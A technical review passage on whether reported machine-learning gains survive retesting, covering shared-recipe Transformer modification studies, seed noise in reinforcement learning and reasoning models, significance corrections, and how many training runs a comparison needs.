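An optimizer whose speedup falls from a claimed 2× to 1.3× has lost 70% of its gain, but it is still a real improvement. A 1.3× speedup would save about $2.3 million on a $10 million training run. Counting every exaggerated claim as a failure would therefore greatly overstate the share of nulls. Whether a method counts as a null also depends on which outcome is measured. Lion and Adam-mini, two of the ten optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested, trained at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, so they are roughly null for speed. But they do save memory, which is what their inventors designed them to do.

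These survival shares describe methods that had already beaten a baseline in their inventors' experiments, and most had attracted attention from other researchers. Ideas that failed in the first week never reached a paper, so nobody re-evaluated them, and the shares are therefore not base rates. An automated sweep tries those ideas too, so its share of genuine improvements is probably lower than the share of well-known methods that survive a retest.

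Full tuning also takes too much compute for most sweeps. At 100 trials per method, the number Lucic and colleagues used, a sweep of 1,000 interventions would need 100,000 training runs, even without repeating any result with a new seed. Researchers comparing dozens of changes therefore often use one training recipe for all of them, and accept that it will suit some changes better than others.

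## Transformer changes tested under one shared recipe

To compare many changes under a shared recipe, researchers implement them all in one codebase, fix the data, computing budget and training settings, then train a model with each change and count how many beat the unchanged baseline. The settings aren't tuned for individual models, so no change gains an advantage from extra tuning. But the recipe was usually developed for the baseline, so it may suit the baseline best.

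Two large comparisons of this kind tested changes to the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models. A Transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from other tokens into each token. It scores how relevant each other token is to the current one, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Residual connections add each step's output to its input, and normalization keeps the numbers at a steady scale. Researchers have proposed changes to all these parts.

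### The 2021 comparison

Narang et al. (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 changes on a model with 223 million parameters. They trained each version at full length on web text, and ran five trainings an eighth as long to measure noise. They then trained each version further on language understanding (the SuperGLUE benchmark), summarization and factual questions. Separately, they trained each version from scratch to translate English into German.

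The results table has 51 variants, since some changes come in several versions. Fifteen had a lower final loss than the baseline's 1.838, one tied and 35 were worse. Only six beat the baseline on all five measures. Three were new activation functions for the feed-forward network (GeGLU, ReGLU and SwiGLU), and one was a simpler normalization called RMS Norm. The other two, Mixture of Experts and Switch Transformer, add many parameters but use only some of them for each token.

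Some of the 15 improvements in loss are tiny. The baseline's five short runs had a standard deviation of 0.005. If full runs vary as much, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.007, so only gaps above roughly 0.014, or two standard deviations, can be distinguished from noise. By that standard, 10 variants were better than the baseline, 13 were indistinguishable from it and 28 were worse. More variants did harm than made no clear difference, though some of the 28 were meant to save parameters or computation. Several share weights between layers to shrink the model, and the Funnel Transformer uses about a sixth of the baseline's computation.

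Fedus and colleagues also repeated most of the experiment with a different way of encoding each word's position in the text. Twelve of the 15 variants again had a lower loss than the matching baseline. The other three had beaten their baseline by only 0.004, 0.007 and 0.011 the first time.

The number of variants that beat the baseline depends heavily on the measure. Only 8 of the 51 did so on summarization, but 28 did on SuperGLUE. One variant with exactly the baseline's loss scored 75.8 on SuperGLUE, against 71.7 for the baseline. Four variants that changed only the model's shape, two deeper and two shallower, also scored higher than the baseline. The baseline's SuperGLUE score was probably low by chance, which would make every variant look better on that test.

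The changes that helped fell into three overlapping groups:

- Small changes, such as new activation functions or RMS Norm.
- Changes that add parameters or slow training down. One of them, the mixture of softmaxes, made training almost 40% slower.
- Changes that researchers had originally developed in the same codebase, such as Switch Transformer and some versions of a design called Synthesizer.

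The last group suggests that a method's success depends on details of the code and settings around it. Five of the six all-round winners come from papers by Noam Shazeer or William Fedus, who both took part in the comparison. This overlap doesn't make the gains false, and SwiGLU and RMS Norm have since become standard in open language models, as have mixture-of-experts designs in very large ones.

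Other methods might have beaten the baseline with better settings, so Fedus and colleagues tuned one of them, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. After the shorter training, its loss was 2.40, against 2.18 for the baseline. They tried 25 configurations, varying the number of repetitions, the learning-rate schedule, the model's width and some internal functions. Only two improved on the original, and the best reached 2.265, closing about 60% of the gap to the baseline.

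### The 2026 comparison

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) updated the study. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens each, using the same learning rate and data for every method. They scored each model by its average accuracy on 12 downstream tasks, which test abilities such as commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension.

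The 2026 baseline was much stronger than the 2021 one and already included SwiGLU and RMS Norm. GeGLU, which both studies tested, beat the 2021 baseline on all five measures but improved on the 2026 baseline by only 0.05 points, because GeGLU and SwiGLU are nearly the same.

Zhao and colleagues refer to 20 modifications, but one is the baseline, so they tested 19. The table gives each modification's gain or loss in percentage points. The z-score is that difference divided by 0.208, the standard deviation of three baseline runs.

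| Change | What it does | Difference at 1.2B | z | Difference at 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets below-average attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +4.5 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Normalizes at different points in attention and feed-forward | +0.67 | +3.2 | diverged |
| QK-Norm | Normalizes the vectors that attention compares | +0.53 | +2.5 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalizes before and after each step | +0.51 | +2.5 | +0.99 |
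| ReLU² | Uses a squared activation function | +0.49 | +2.4 | +0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Lets some parts of attention mask tokens for others | +0.45 | +2.2 | +1.07 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Combines the two | +0.34 | +1.6 | +1.69 |
| Gated + QK-Norm | Adds a gate to attention's output | +0.26 | +1.2 | not tested |
| Softmax-Cap | Clips extreme attention scores | +0.25 | +1.2 | not tested |
| Selective + QK-Norm | Combines the two | +0.23 | +1.1 | +1.18 |
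| Value-Residual | Reuses first-layer information in later attention | +0.17 | +0.8 | not tested |
| GeGLU | Uses a different activation function | +0.05 | +0.2 | not tested |
| DenseFormer | Averages the outputs of all earlier layers | −0.20 | −1.0 | not tested |
| Diff-Attn | Subtracts one attention pattern from another | −0.50 | −2.5 | not tested |
| LayerScale | Starts each step's contribution near zero | −0.91 | −4.4 | not tested |
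| HyperConnections | Adds a second residual path | −2.03 | −9.8 | diverged |
| AttnRes | Chooses among earlier layers by attention | −6.11 | −29.5 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | Scales attention scores with text length | −6.21 | −29.9 | diverged |
| Sigmoid Attention | Replaces softmax with separate weights | −16.12 | −77.7 | −18.03 |

Six changes improved the score by more than two standard deviations, seven fell within the noise band, and six made it worse. With 19 tests at the 5% level, a few false positives are likely. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.26% here. Zhao and colleagues calculate that two of the improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, remain significant after this correction, as do five of the six harmful changes.

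They then trained 13 of the configurations, including the baseline, with 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm diverged, meaning that training broke down and the model's numbers became meaningless, with all three seeds they tried, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. SSMax and HyperConnections also diverged. All seven of the promising changes that finished training beat the 3B baseline, but their ranking changed. QK-Norm + GeGLU rose from seventh to first, while Softpick fell from first to sixth.

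How much of a failure this is depends on the threshold. None of the changes gained a full point at 1.2B, so none was a genuine improvement by the one-point threshold from the earlier examples. With a half-point threshold, four were, assuming the measured gains are accurate.

#### When training loss misses a failure

The 2021 study relied mainly on training loss, which ranked the variants in nearly the same order as their SuperGLUE scores (a rank correlation of 0.87). The correlation was weaker for factual questions, at 0.69. Loss was a much worse guide to the performance of Sigmoid Attention, whose loss on held-out text was only about 2% higher than the baseline's but whose average score was 32.2, compared with the baseline's 48.3. A search that kept or rejected changes by loss alone could easily have ranked it just below the baseline. AttnRes had a loss 13% above the baseline's, but its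 score was only 6 points lower.

Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the drop to LAMBADA, a task that requires predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero. They report losses of 3 to 8 points on each of the other eleven tasks. Together, these losses would lower the average by at most 11 points, which is inconsistent with the 16-point drop. A score of 32 is roughly what a model would get by guessing on the multiple-choice tasks and failing LAMBADA completely.

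The model may therefore have broken down at test time in a way that couldn't show up in the loss. One possible cause is that this version of Sigmoid Attention divides its weights by the length of the text. Every training and validation text had 1,024 tokens, but test questions are usually much shorter. If the code divides by the question's length, attention's outputs would be many times larger than in training.

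### What three baseline runs can support

Zhao and colleagues ran 17 of the 19 changes only once at 1.2B, so those z-scores depend on how accurately three baseline runs, which scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53, estimate the noise. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.11 to 1.3 points.

Their significance test treats 0.208 as the exact standard deviation and reads the p-value (how often chance alone would give a difference this large) from the normal curve. The t distribution is the correct choice when the standard deviation is itself an estimate. It has two degrees of freedom here, one fewer than the number of baseline runs, and much fatter tails than the normal curve. The baseline's average is uncertain too, which shrinks each z-score slightly:

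t = z / √(1 + 1/3), and p = 1 − |t| / √(t² + 2)

For HybridNorm, z = 3.19 becomes t = 2.76, and the p-value rises from 0.0014 to 0.11. If a change had no effect, a single run would differ from the baseline by at least this much about one time in nine.

| Change (one run each) | p, normal curve | p, t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| HybridNorm | 0.0014 | 0.11 |
| Sandwich Norm | 0.014 | 0.17 |
| ReLU² | 0.018 | 0.18 |
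| Selective Attention | 0.032 | 0.20 |
| Diff-Attn | 0.014 | 0.17 |
| LayerScale | 0.00001 | 0.06 |
| HyperConnections | below 0.00001 | 0.014 |
| AttnRes | below 0.00001 | 0.0015 |
| SSMax | below 0.00001 | 0.0015 |
| Sigmoid Attention | below 0.00001 | 0.0002 |

Only AttnRes, SSMax and Sigmoid Attention now remain significant after the Bonferroni correction, and all three are harmful. An improvement measured with a single run would have to be about 4.7 points to remain significant, five times the largest gain in the study. Flagging anything beyond two standard deviations also produces more false positives than the expected 5%, because it flags about 22% of changes that have no effect. These false positives tend to occur together because every change is compared with the same three baseline runs.

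The noise estimate is probably about right, though. QK-Norm and Softpick, each run with three seeds, varied a little less than the baseline, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.13. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which used models with 3 billion parameters and a different set of tasks, three baseline seeds scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, a standard deviation of 0.25.

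Zhao and colleagues also retrained their baseline on another brand of chip, and its average score changed by only 0.01 points. That was partly luck, because scores on single tasks rose or fell by up to 2.9 points. If those differences are independent, they imply that the average has a standard deviation of about 0.25 points per run, again close to 0.208.

If all methods are about equally noisy, we can pool the nine runs of the baseline, QK-Norm and Softpick, which gives a standard deviation of 0.17 with six degrees of freedom. The p-value is then about 0.013 for HybridNorm, just under 0.05 for Sandwich Norm and ReLU², and just above 0.05 for Selective Attention. None of the four is significant after correction for 19 tests, but they look more promising than they do under the stricter calculation.

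The estimate could still be too low. Zhao and colleagues write in their methods section that each seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the data, but in their appendix they write that the order stayed fixed. If the appendix is right, their estimate leaves out the noise from data order.

A single seed can also, by chance, make a method look better than it is. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) tested a different design at 123 million parameters. One seed gave one version one of its best results and the version it was compared with one of its worst, so comparing the two at that seed exaggerated the gap between them.

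#### Softpick and QK-Norm

Softpick's evidence is stronger than HybridNorm's because it comes from three seeds instead of one. Those seeds scored 49.22, 49.05 and 49.31, and the lowest beat the baseline's best run by half a point. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different amounts of noise, gives a p-value of 0.0053.

Zhao and colleagues gave Softpick extra seeds because it was the strongest of its kind, so the number of methods in the study does affect this test, although they say it doesn't. Multiplying the p-value by 19 gives 0.10, which just misses significance. But the two new seeds averaged 49.18, almost the same as the first, and they should have scored lower if the first score had been mostly luck. Softpick is therefore probably a real improvement of a little under one point at 1.2B.

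QK-Norm improved scores by an average of about 0.64 points across three seeds (p = 0.015), a larger gain than in its first run. The three combinations that include it also scored above the baseline at 1.2B, and the top three methods at 3B all use it. Together these results are good evidence that QK-Norm helps, though none is conclusive on its own.

#### The 3B runs and the noise band

All seven gains at 3B are measured against the same single baseline run, so they are not independent replications. As with SuperGLUE in 2021, an unlucky baseline would have made every change look good. But the smallest gain was 0.93 points, so an unlucky baseline could explain all seven only if it had scored about four standard deviations too low. Some of the changes almost certainly help, but it's hard to tell which.

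Softmax-Cap limits attention scores, but at this text length the scores almost never reach the limit, so it is practically a second copy of the baseline. At 1.2B it scored 0.25 points higher than the baseline, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Running it at 3B would have been a useful check on whether the baseline there was unusually low.

The seven changes in the noise band at 1.2B aren't automatically nulls. With a threshold of one point, six of them do pass the pair of equivalence tests that Lakens recommends, even with the t distribution. The exception is QK-Norm + GeGLU, which went on to have the largest gain at 3B. One of the six, Selective + QK-Norm, gained 1.2 points there. A null at one size may not be a null at the next. (Estimating how many of the 19 are nulls would take the whole spread of z-scores, not just a count of the significant ones.)

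### Is a fixed recipe fair to new methods?

The main objection to both studies is that a fixed recipe penalizes methods that need their own settings. Fedus and colleagues reply that a useful improvement shouldn't depend much on hyperparameters. They add that if settings were the problem, some methods should have happened to suit the shared ones, but very few showed a gain. Zhao and colleagues answer that tuning each method would bring back the unfairness that a shared recipe removes. They also point out that QK-Norm and Softpick helped without retuning.

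These replies are good if the question is whether a change helps when someone drops it into an existing recipe. Many engineers want to know that, and an automated sweep without tuning measures the same thing. But the replies don't show that the rejected methods are useless. The argument from luck is weak because the 2021 settings came from T5, a model almost identical to the baseline, so the baseline started with settings that suited it and a new method could get suitable ones only by luck. Fedus and colleagues themselves switched to another optimizer for two methods that did badly with the shared one. Shared settings would also have handicapped some methods in the comparisons of optimizers under equal tuning.

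The 2026 recipe of Zhao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003, which may be too low even for its own baseline. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, searched a wide range of rates for a standard Transformer of nearly the same size and found that the best were 0.002 and 0.003, about seven to ten times higher. That study used different data and trained for much longer, so the best rate for Zhao and colleagues may have been lower than these. But a low rate could hide part of QK-Norm's benefit. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, found that QK-Norm makes language models much less sensitive to the learning rate, which doesn't help when the rate is fixed and low.

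#### Reimplemented methods

Zhao and colleagues also tested some methods in versions that differ from the published ones, most clearly Sigmoid Attention. Ramapuram and colleagues found that it needs a negative bias of about −log *n*, where *n* is the length of the text, to keep attention's outputs small early in training. With that bias, a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 49.5% on nine tasks, against 49.4% for softmax. On longer texts they also needed an extra normalization layer, and with it a 7-billion-parameter model scored 59.6%, against 59.0% for softmax. Zhao and colleagues instead started with a bias of zero and divided by *n*, a version that Ramapuram and colleagues had already found to perform worse. The 16-point drop is therefore evidence against that version, not the one that Ramapuram and colleagues recommend.

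Softpick differs in the opposite direction. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, define it for attention scores *x* as

softpick(x)ᵢ = max(e^(xᵢ) − 1, 0) / Σⱼ |e^(xⱼ) − 1|

Zhao and colleagues computed the ordinary softmax, subtracted 1/*n* from each weight and replaced negative results with zero. Zuhri and colleagues found that their own version matched softmax at 340 million parameters but did clearly worse at 1.8 billion with the same settings, scoring 4 to 6 points lower on several tasks. The best performer in the 2026 study is therefore a new function that shares the original's name and seems to work better, so its result doesn't replicate a published gain.

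HyperConnections had a similar problem. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reported significant gains in language models, but Zhao and colleagues left out half of the method because their codebase couldn't accommodate it. The divergence at 3B may still reflect a real weakness. *xHC* (2026) describes a later version that constrains how the paths mix in order to keep large models stable.

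The result for AttnRes is less clear. Zhao and colleagues checked their code against the original paper, but they divide the scores that choose among layers by about 45, the square root of the model's width. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the method without this division, which would keep the model closer to a plain average of its earlier layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a large model released later that year, uses a close variant of AttnRes, though that doesn't prove the variant helps.

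*HybridNorm* (2025) reports better results for the method. Its 1.2-billion-parameter models that used HybridNorm had a lower loss than ordinary ones throughout training on a trillion tokens. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that different settings might stop HybridNorm from diverging at 3 billion parameters.

An agent running a sweep will make similar changes when a method doesn't fit its codebase. If the altered version fails, the log will record the intervention as harmful, even if the published method works.

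#### Training that is too short

Some improvements may also need longer training to show up. Allen-Zhu studied Canon layers, which mix each token's information directly with that of the three tokens before it. In earlier, carefully tuned experiments with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gains from Canon layers were generally smaller than the variation between seeds. Allen-Zhu then trained Transformers with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens, at the two best learning rates for each. Models with Canon layers won all eight matched comparisons, with gains of 0.8 to 1.5 points in the average score across 13 benchmarks. In each setting, the worst model with Canon layers beat the best one without them. At 8 billion parameters, the model with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer tokens than the one without them to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad test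 of knowledge.

Allen-Zhu concludes that the earlier null result "was therefore not evidence against Canon". This goes slightly too far, since the result did count against a large gain at the smaller budget. The later runs also used better data, and Allen-Zhu can't say whether the data or the longer training made the difference. Still, Zhao and colleagues trained on only 23 billion tokens, less than a quarter of the budget at which the gain from Canon layers couldn't be distinguished from noise. Some of the changes that fell within their noise band could help in longer training.

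Small gains can also add up. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, tested changes one at a time on a well-tuned baseline with 1.5 billion parameters. Some, such as a new learning-rate schedule, only matched the baseline's loss or improved it slightly. It then combined the successful changes, including QK-Norm and a new optimizer, in a model with 3 billion parameters, which reached the baseline's final loss with 30–40% fewer tokens.

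## Repeated runs in reinforcement learning and language-model reasoning

Equal tuning removes one method's unfair advantage, but researchers also need repeated runs with new seeds to estimate how much of a gain could be luck. When Zhao and colleagues trained their baseline Transformer three times, the scores differed by less than half a point, but scores in reinforcement learning often vary much more between runs.

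In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the highly rewarded actions more likely. The model therefore generates its own training data, and a few lucky early successes can change what it learns afterwards. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives an extreme example. A small language model practiced school math problems with a prompt that initially led to correct answers only 0.23% of the time. Each training step used 256 answers, so early steps averaged about 0.6 correct answers. With one random seed, accuracy rose from zero to 8.9% in 80 steps. With another seed and the same settings, it reached only about 1.3%.

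### Simulated robots and video games

The best-known warning comes from Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups as if they were rival methods. The average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

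These figures are averages of tests along the whole learning curve, not from one test on the final scores. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits produce a much larger difference between the groups than others. The example therefore shows that five runs can mislead badly, but it doesn't show how often this happens. At the time, many papers averaged fewer than five runs, and some reported only the best of several runs.

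The choice of implementation also mattered. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of the same algorithm with the same network size, and the average scores on HalfCheetah were 1,939, 834 and 205.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give a similar example with a more conventional test. They compared two algorithms that perform equally well on HalfCheetah, using five seeds each. The test gave p = 0.031, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points. A test at the 5% level will sometimes produce false positives like this, but a researcher who saw only this result could have published it as an improvement.

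Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much luck affects results on a whole benchmark, Atari 100k, in which an algorithm learns each of 26 video games from two to three hours of play. Most papers had reported three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five well-known algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small random sets of these runs to see what researchers might have reported with fewer runs.

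Papers usually rescaled each game's score so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, averaged over runs, and reported the median game. Some published medians turned out to be far above or below what the algorithm scores on average. Two published rankings became doubtful:

- OTR had a higher published score than DER, another variant of the same older algorithm, with five runs each. The 100 runs suggest that DER may be better.
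- CURL also had a higher published score than DER, but its paper used a protocol based on maximum scores. Under that protocol, DER scores far above CURL's published result, and the 100 runs strongly favor DER. More seeds alone wouldn't have fixed this mistake, because the two scores measured different things.

Agarwal and colleagues found that estimating the median reasonably precisely takes 50 to 100 runs. The median of 26 games depends only on the one or two games in the middle, so the other games don't average out luck in those. They compared an algorithm called SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Establishing a 25% improvement took 25 runs, and establishing a 10% improvement took 100 runs. Even with no improvement, two sets of 100 runs could differ by 20%.

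They recommend dropping the lowest and highest quarters of the run scores and averaging the rest. This average is much more stable than the median, so it needs fewer runs.

### Reasoning models scored again

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason. The model writes out a solution to a math problem, a program checks the final answer, and correct answers earn a reward. By early 2025, many papers were reporting gains from new versions of this method. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) scored the released models again, using the same software and hardware for all of them.

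They didn't retrain any of the models. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time, and the seeds in this study controlled only those random picks. Scores on small tests still moved by 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 competition problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points. (Hochlehnert and colleagues call the 5 to 15 points a standard deviation, but no standard deviation in their main results exceeds 9, so it is probably the gap between the lowest and highest scores.)

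Nine of the models started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had learned from the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Researchers then used reinforcement learning to try to improve it. The table gives each model's gain over the starting model in percentage points. The last column averages the gains on all six math tests in the study.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests |
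|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 | +4.6 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 | +4.7 | +4.5 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 | +1.7 | +3.1 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.9 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| L1-Max | −1.0 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 | +2.4 | −0.4 |
| L1-Exact | −4.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly. They point out that the gains on AIME 2024 fall within the range of the starting model's scores across seeds. This comparison understates the evidence for improvement, because each AIME score is an average over ten evaluations, so its error is only about a third as large as the spread of single evaluations. The six-test averages are even more precise, with a standard error of about 0.6 to 0.7 points for each gain. By that measure, DeepScaleR, FastCuRL and II-Thought are clearly better than the starting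 model, and STILL-3 probably is too.

The other five models score within one point of the starting model. The gains of 10–15% originally reported for the Open-RS models on several of these tests disappeared. The two L1 models were designed mainly to give shorter answers, so equal accuracy would be a good result for them.

However, these standard errors measure only the randomness in a trained model's answers. The study scored one released model per method, so it can show that DeepScaleR is a better model than its starting point, but not that its training recipe would work again with another seed. Reimers and Gurevych found the same difference between comparing trained models and comparing methods.

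Whether a result counts as an improvement also depends on the baseline. Oat-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning to a math model with 7 billion parameters, raised its score on the MATH500 test from 64.3% to 79.4%. But the original developer's instruction-tuned version of that model scores 82.9%.

Gains from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions, held up much better. One ordinary 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.3% on AIME 2024 and 7.3% on AIME 2025. OpenThinker, a version fine-tuned on solutions from stronger models, scored 30.5% and 26.0%, and its successor scored 53.0% and 41.0%. These gains are far too large to be sampling luck, although the successor did slightly worse than the original model on one of the six tests.

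These results don't allow a fair comparison of the two kinds of training, because the nine models in the table started from a model that supervised fine-tuning had already improved, whereas the OpenThinker models started from one without that training. The easy gains were therefore already gone for the nine models.

### Training, sampling and question noise

The score of a language model contains at least three kinds of noise:

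- **Training noise** is the variation between models trained with different seeds.
- **Sampling noise** is the variation between repeated answers from one trained model.
- **Question noise** arises because the test contains only some of the questions it could have contained.

Suppose researchers train a method n times, evaluate each trained model k times, and use m questions. The variance of the average score is roughly

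variance ≈ T²/n + S²/(n × k) + Q²/m

where T is the standard deviation between training runs, S is the standard deviation between repeated evaluations of one model, and Q describes how much success rates differ between questions. Evaluating one model a thousand times almost eliminates the middle term but leaves the first term untouched. Only more training runs reduce training noise. If both methods answer the same questions, much of the question noise cancels out. (Searches in which agents choose their own changes add another kind, because a repeated search may try different changes.)

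Training noise varies widely between experiments. *WinDOM* (2026) describes a small model that learns to locate items on a computer screen. Three reinforcement learning runs started from the same model and differed only in the training seed. During testing, each trained model always gave its most likely answer, which removed sampling noise. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the test.

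Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, got a very different result when they fine-tuned a larger model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The usual error bar for a test of that size, which covers only question noise, would have been ±3.4 points. The extra runs invalidated five conclusions that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had already written down about which data and recipes worked best. But the model reasoned in Greek with all three seeds, and the typical length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words.

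Reports of statistical significance often leave out training noise. In *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026), a change to reinforcement learning for models that read images improved accuracy by 1.0 point with one training seed and 0.7 with another. Pooling 21,342 question records gave p = 0.00027. The p-value is so small because there were many questions, and it is little help in predicting the result of a third training run. The paper acknowledges that two seeds can't establish the distribution of results across seeds.

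*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) handles this issue better. Its confidence intervals also account only for the choice of problems, but it separately adds the variance between two training runs of its baseline. It concludes that it can't detect effects smaller than about 3 points, and makes no claims based on smaller differences.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs follows from a short calculation. If both methods have a standard deviation of σ between runs, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To pass a two-sided 5% test, the measured gain must exceed 1.96 standard errors. Measured gains vary around the true gain Δ, so for the test to succeed 80% of the time, Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

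n ≈ 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, applies this formula to runs with a standard deviation of about 5 points. For a true gain of 3 points, n is 2 × 25 × 7.84 / 9, or about 44 runs for each method and 88 in total.

| Standard deviation between runs | Gain of 1 point | Gain of 2 points | Gain of 3 points | Gain of 5 points |
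|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 63 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 points | 393 | 99 | 44 | 16 |

The smallest entries are somewhat too low, because the formula assumes that σ is known. With three runs of each method, a standard deviation of 5 and a true gain of 3 points, the power is only about 11%.

At 44 runs each, a sweep of 1,000 interventions would need 44,000 training runs, plus those for the baseline. If the interventions share one baseline, and researchers run it often enough to make its noise negligible, each intervention needs only about 22 runs. But a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests roughly triples the number of runs needed.

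Reducing the noise can take less compute than adding runs. The number of runs needed depends on the square of σ, so cutting σ to a third cuts the runs to a ninth. Verma found that storing a model's weights in a compressed 4-bit format had about this effect, reducing the runs needed for one comparison from 56 to about seven. Compression may still reduce accuracy, however. Verma had also claimed, from a single seed, that the compressed model was just as accurate, but later retracted the claim.

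The formula uses σ, the standard deviation between separate training runs. Verma warns against substituting the fluctuations within one run or the error from testing on a limited number of questions. A few runs give only a rough estimate of σ. From the three Greek runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% confidence interval for σ of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting a gain of 3 points would take 10 runs per method at the lower end and more than 1,300 at the upper end.

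### Recent variants of reinforcement learning

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common baseline for training reasoning models. For each question, the model writes several answers, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Researchers have proposed many variants, and some of the 2026 papers repeat all of training with several random seeds.

*Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) makes one of the more careful comparisons, testing a variant called CompPO against GRPO with the same training budget and five seeds each. CompPO finished at 61.4% accuracy and GRPO at 53.8%, and every CompPO run beat every GRPO run. CompPO led by at least 5.4 points at each of three learning rates, so neither a lucky seed nor one poorly chosen learning rate explains the gain. The GRPO baseline was modest, though, with only four answers to each of four questions per update.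 The paper tests a version of GRPO with larger groups, but only once.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a smaller but very steady gain for its variant, VEPO, which beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points in all six comparisons (three seeds at each of two model sizes). Scores varied between seeds by only about half a point, so three runs were enough to detect a gain of this size. Each comparison used the same seed for both methods. The gains varied less than they would have if the two methods' scores had been unrelated, which suggests that sharing the seed canceled some of the noise.

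Other variants improve one outcome but not another. In *QLPO* (2026), a method designed to shorten reasoning scored 69.0% on a 7-billion-parameter model, against 68.7% for GRPO. The standard deviation was about half a point, so the difference is well within the noise. But the method's answers were 27% shorter, and that reduction held across three seeds.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) tests a variant called Cue-GRPO on AIME problems. Across three seeds, it changed single-attempt accuracy by −0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 points. When the model had 256 attempts and needed only one success, the gains were 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. The paper's main experiment used the second seed, which happened to show the largest gain on both measures. A reader who saw only that experiment would probably have concluded that the method also improves single-attempt accuracy.

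All four variants come from papers that proposed them, so they are a selected group. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared many existing methods in a single codebase. Most of the comparison concerned DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers instead of by trial and error. Li used DPO and 19 alternatives to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs per method and each method's default settings, and tested the resulting models on school math problems.

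After a Bonferroni correction, none of the alternatives was significantly better than DPO, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. The data don't support Li's conclusion that changes to the loss function have negligible benefits. The best alternative averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, and 11 of the 19 had higher averages than DPO. DPO's standard deviation was about 2.3 points, so according to the formula, five runs can reliably detect only gains of about 4 points, or almost 6 after the correction, rather than the 1-point gain that Li states five seeds can detect with 80% power.

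Li also found that a bug had made the software ignore the seed when ordering the training data, so for 12 of the 20 methods all five runs ended with exactly the same loss. Identical training seems unlikely to produce the spread in accuracy that Li reports for every method. After fixing the bug, Li retrained a few methods with three seeds each. One of them, IPO, scored 52.2% (standard deviation 0.2 points), against 49.1% (0.6 points) for DPO. IPO had shown no significant gain in the larger comparison.

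The ranking may also change with model size. SimPO was far behind at 1.5 billion parameters but came first at 7 billion, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. Because of the seed bug, the 7-billion-parameter result is effectively a single run.

### Why tuning and repetition are both necessary

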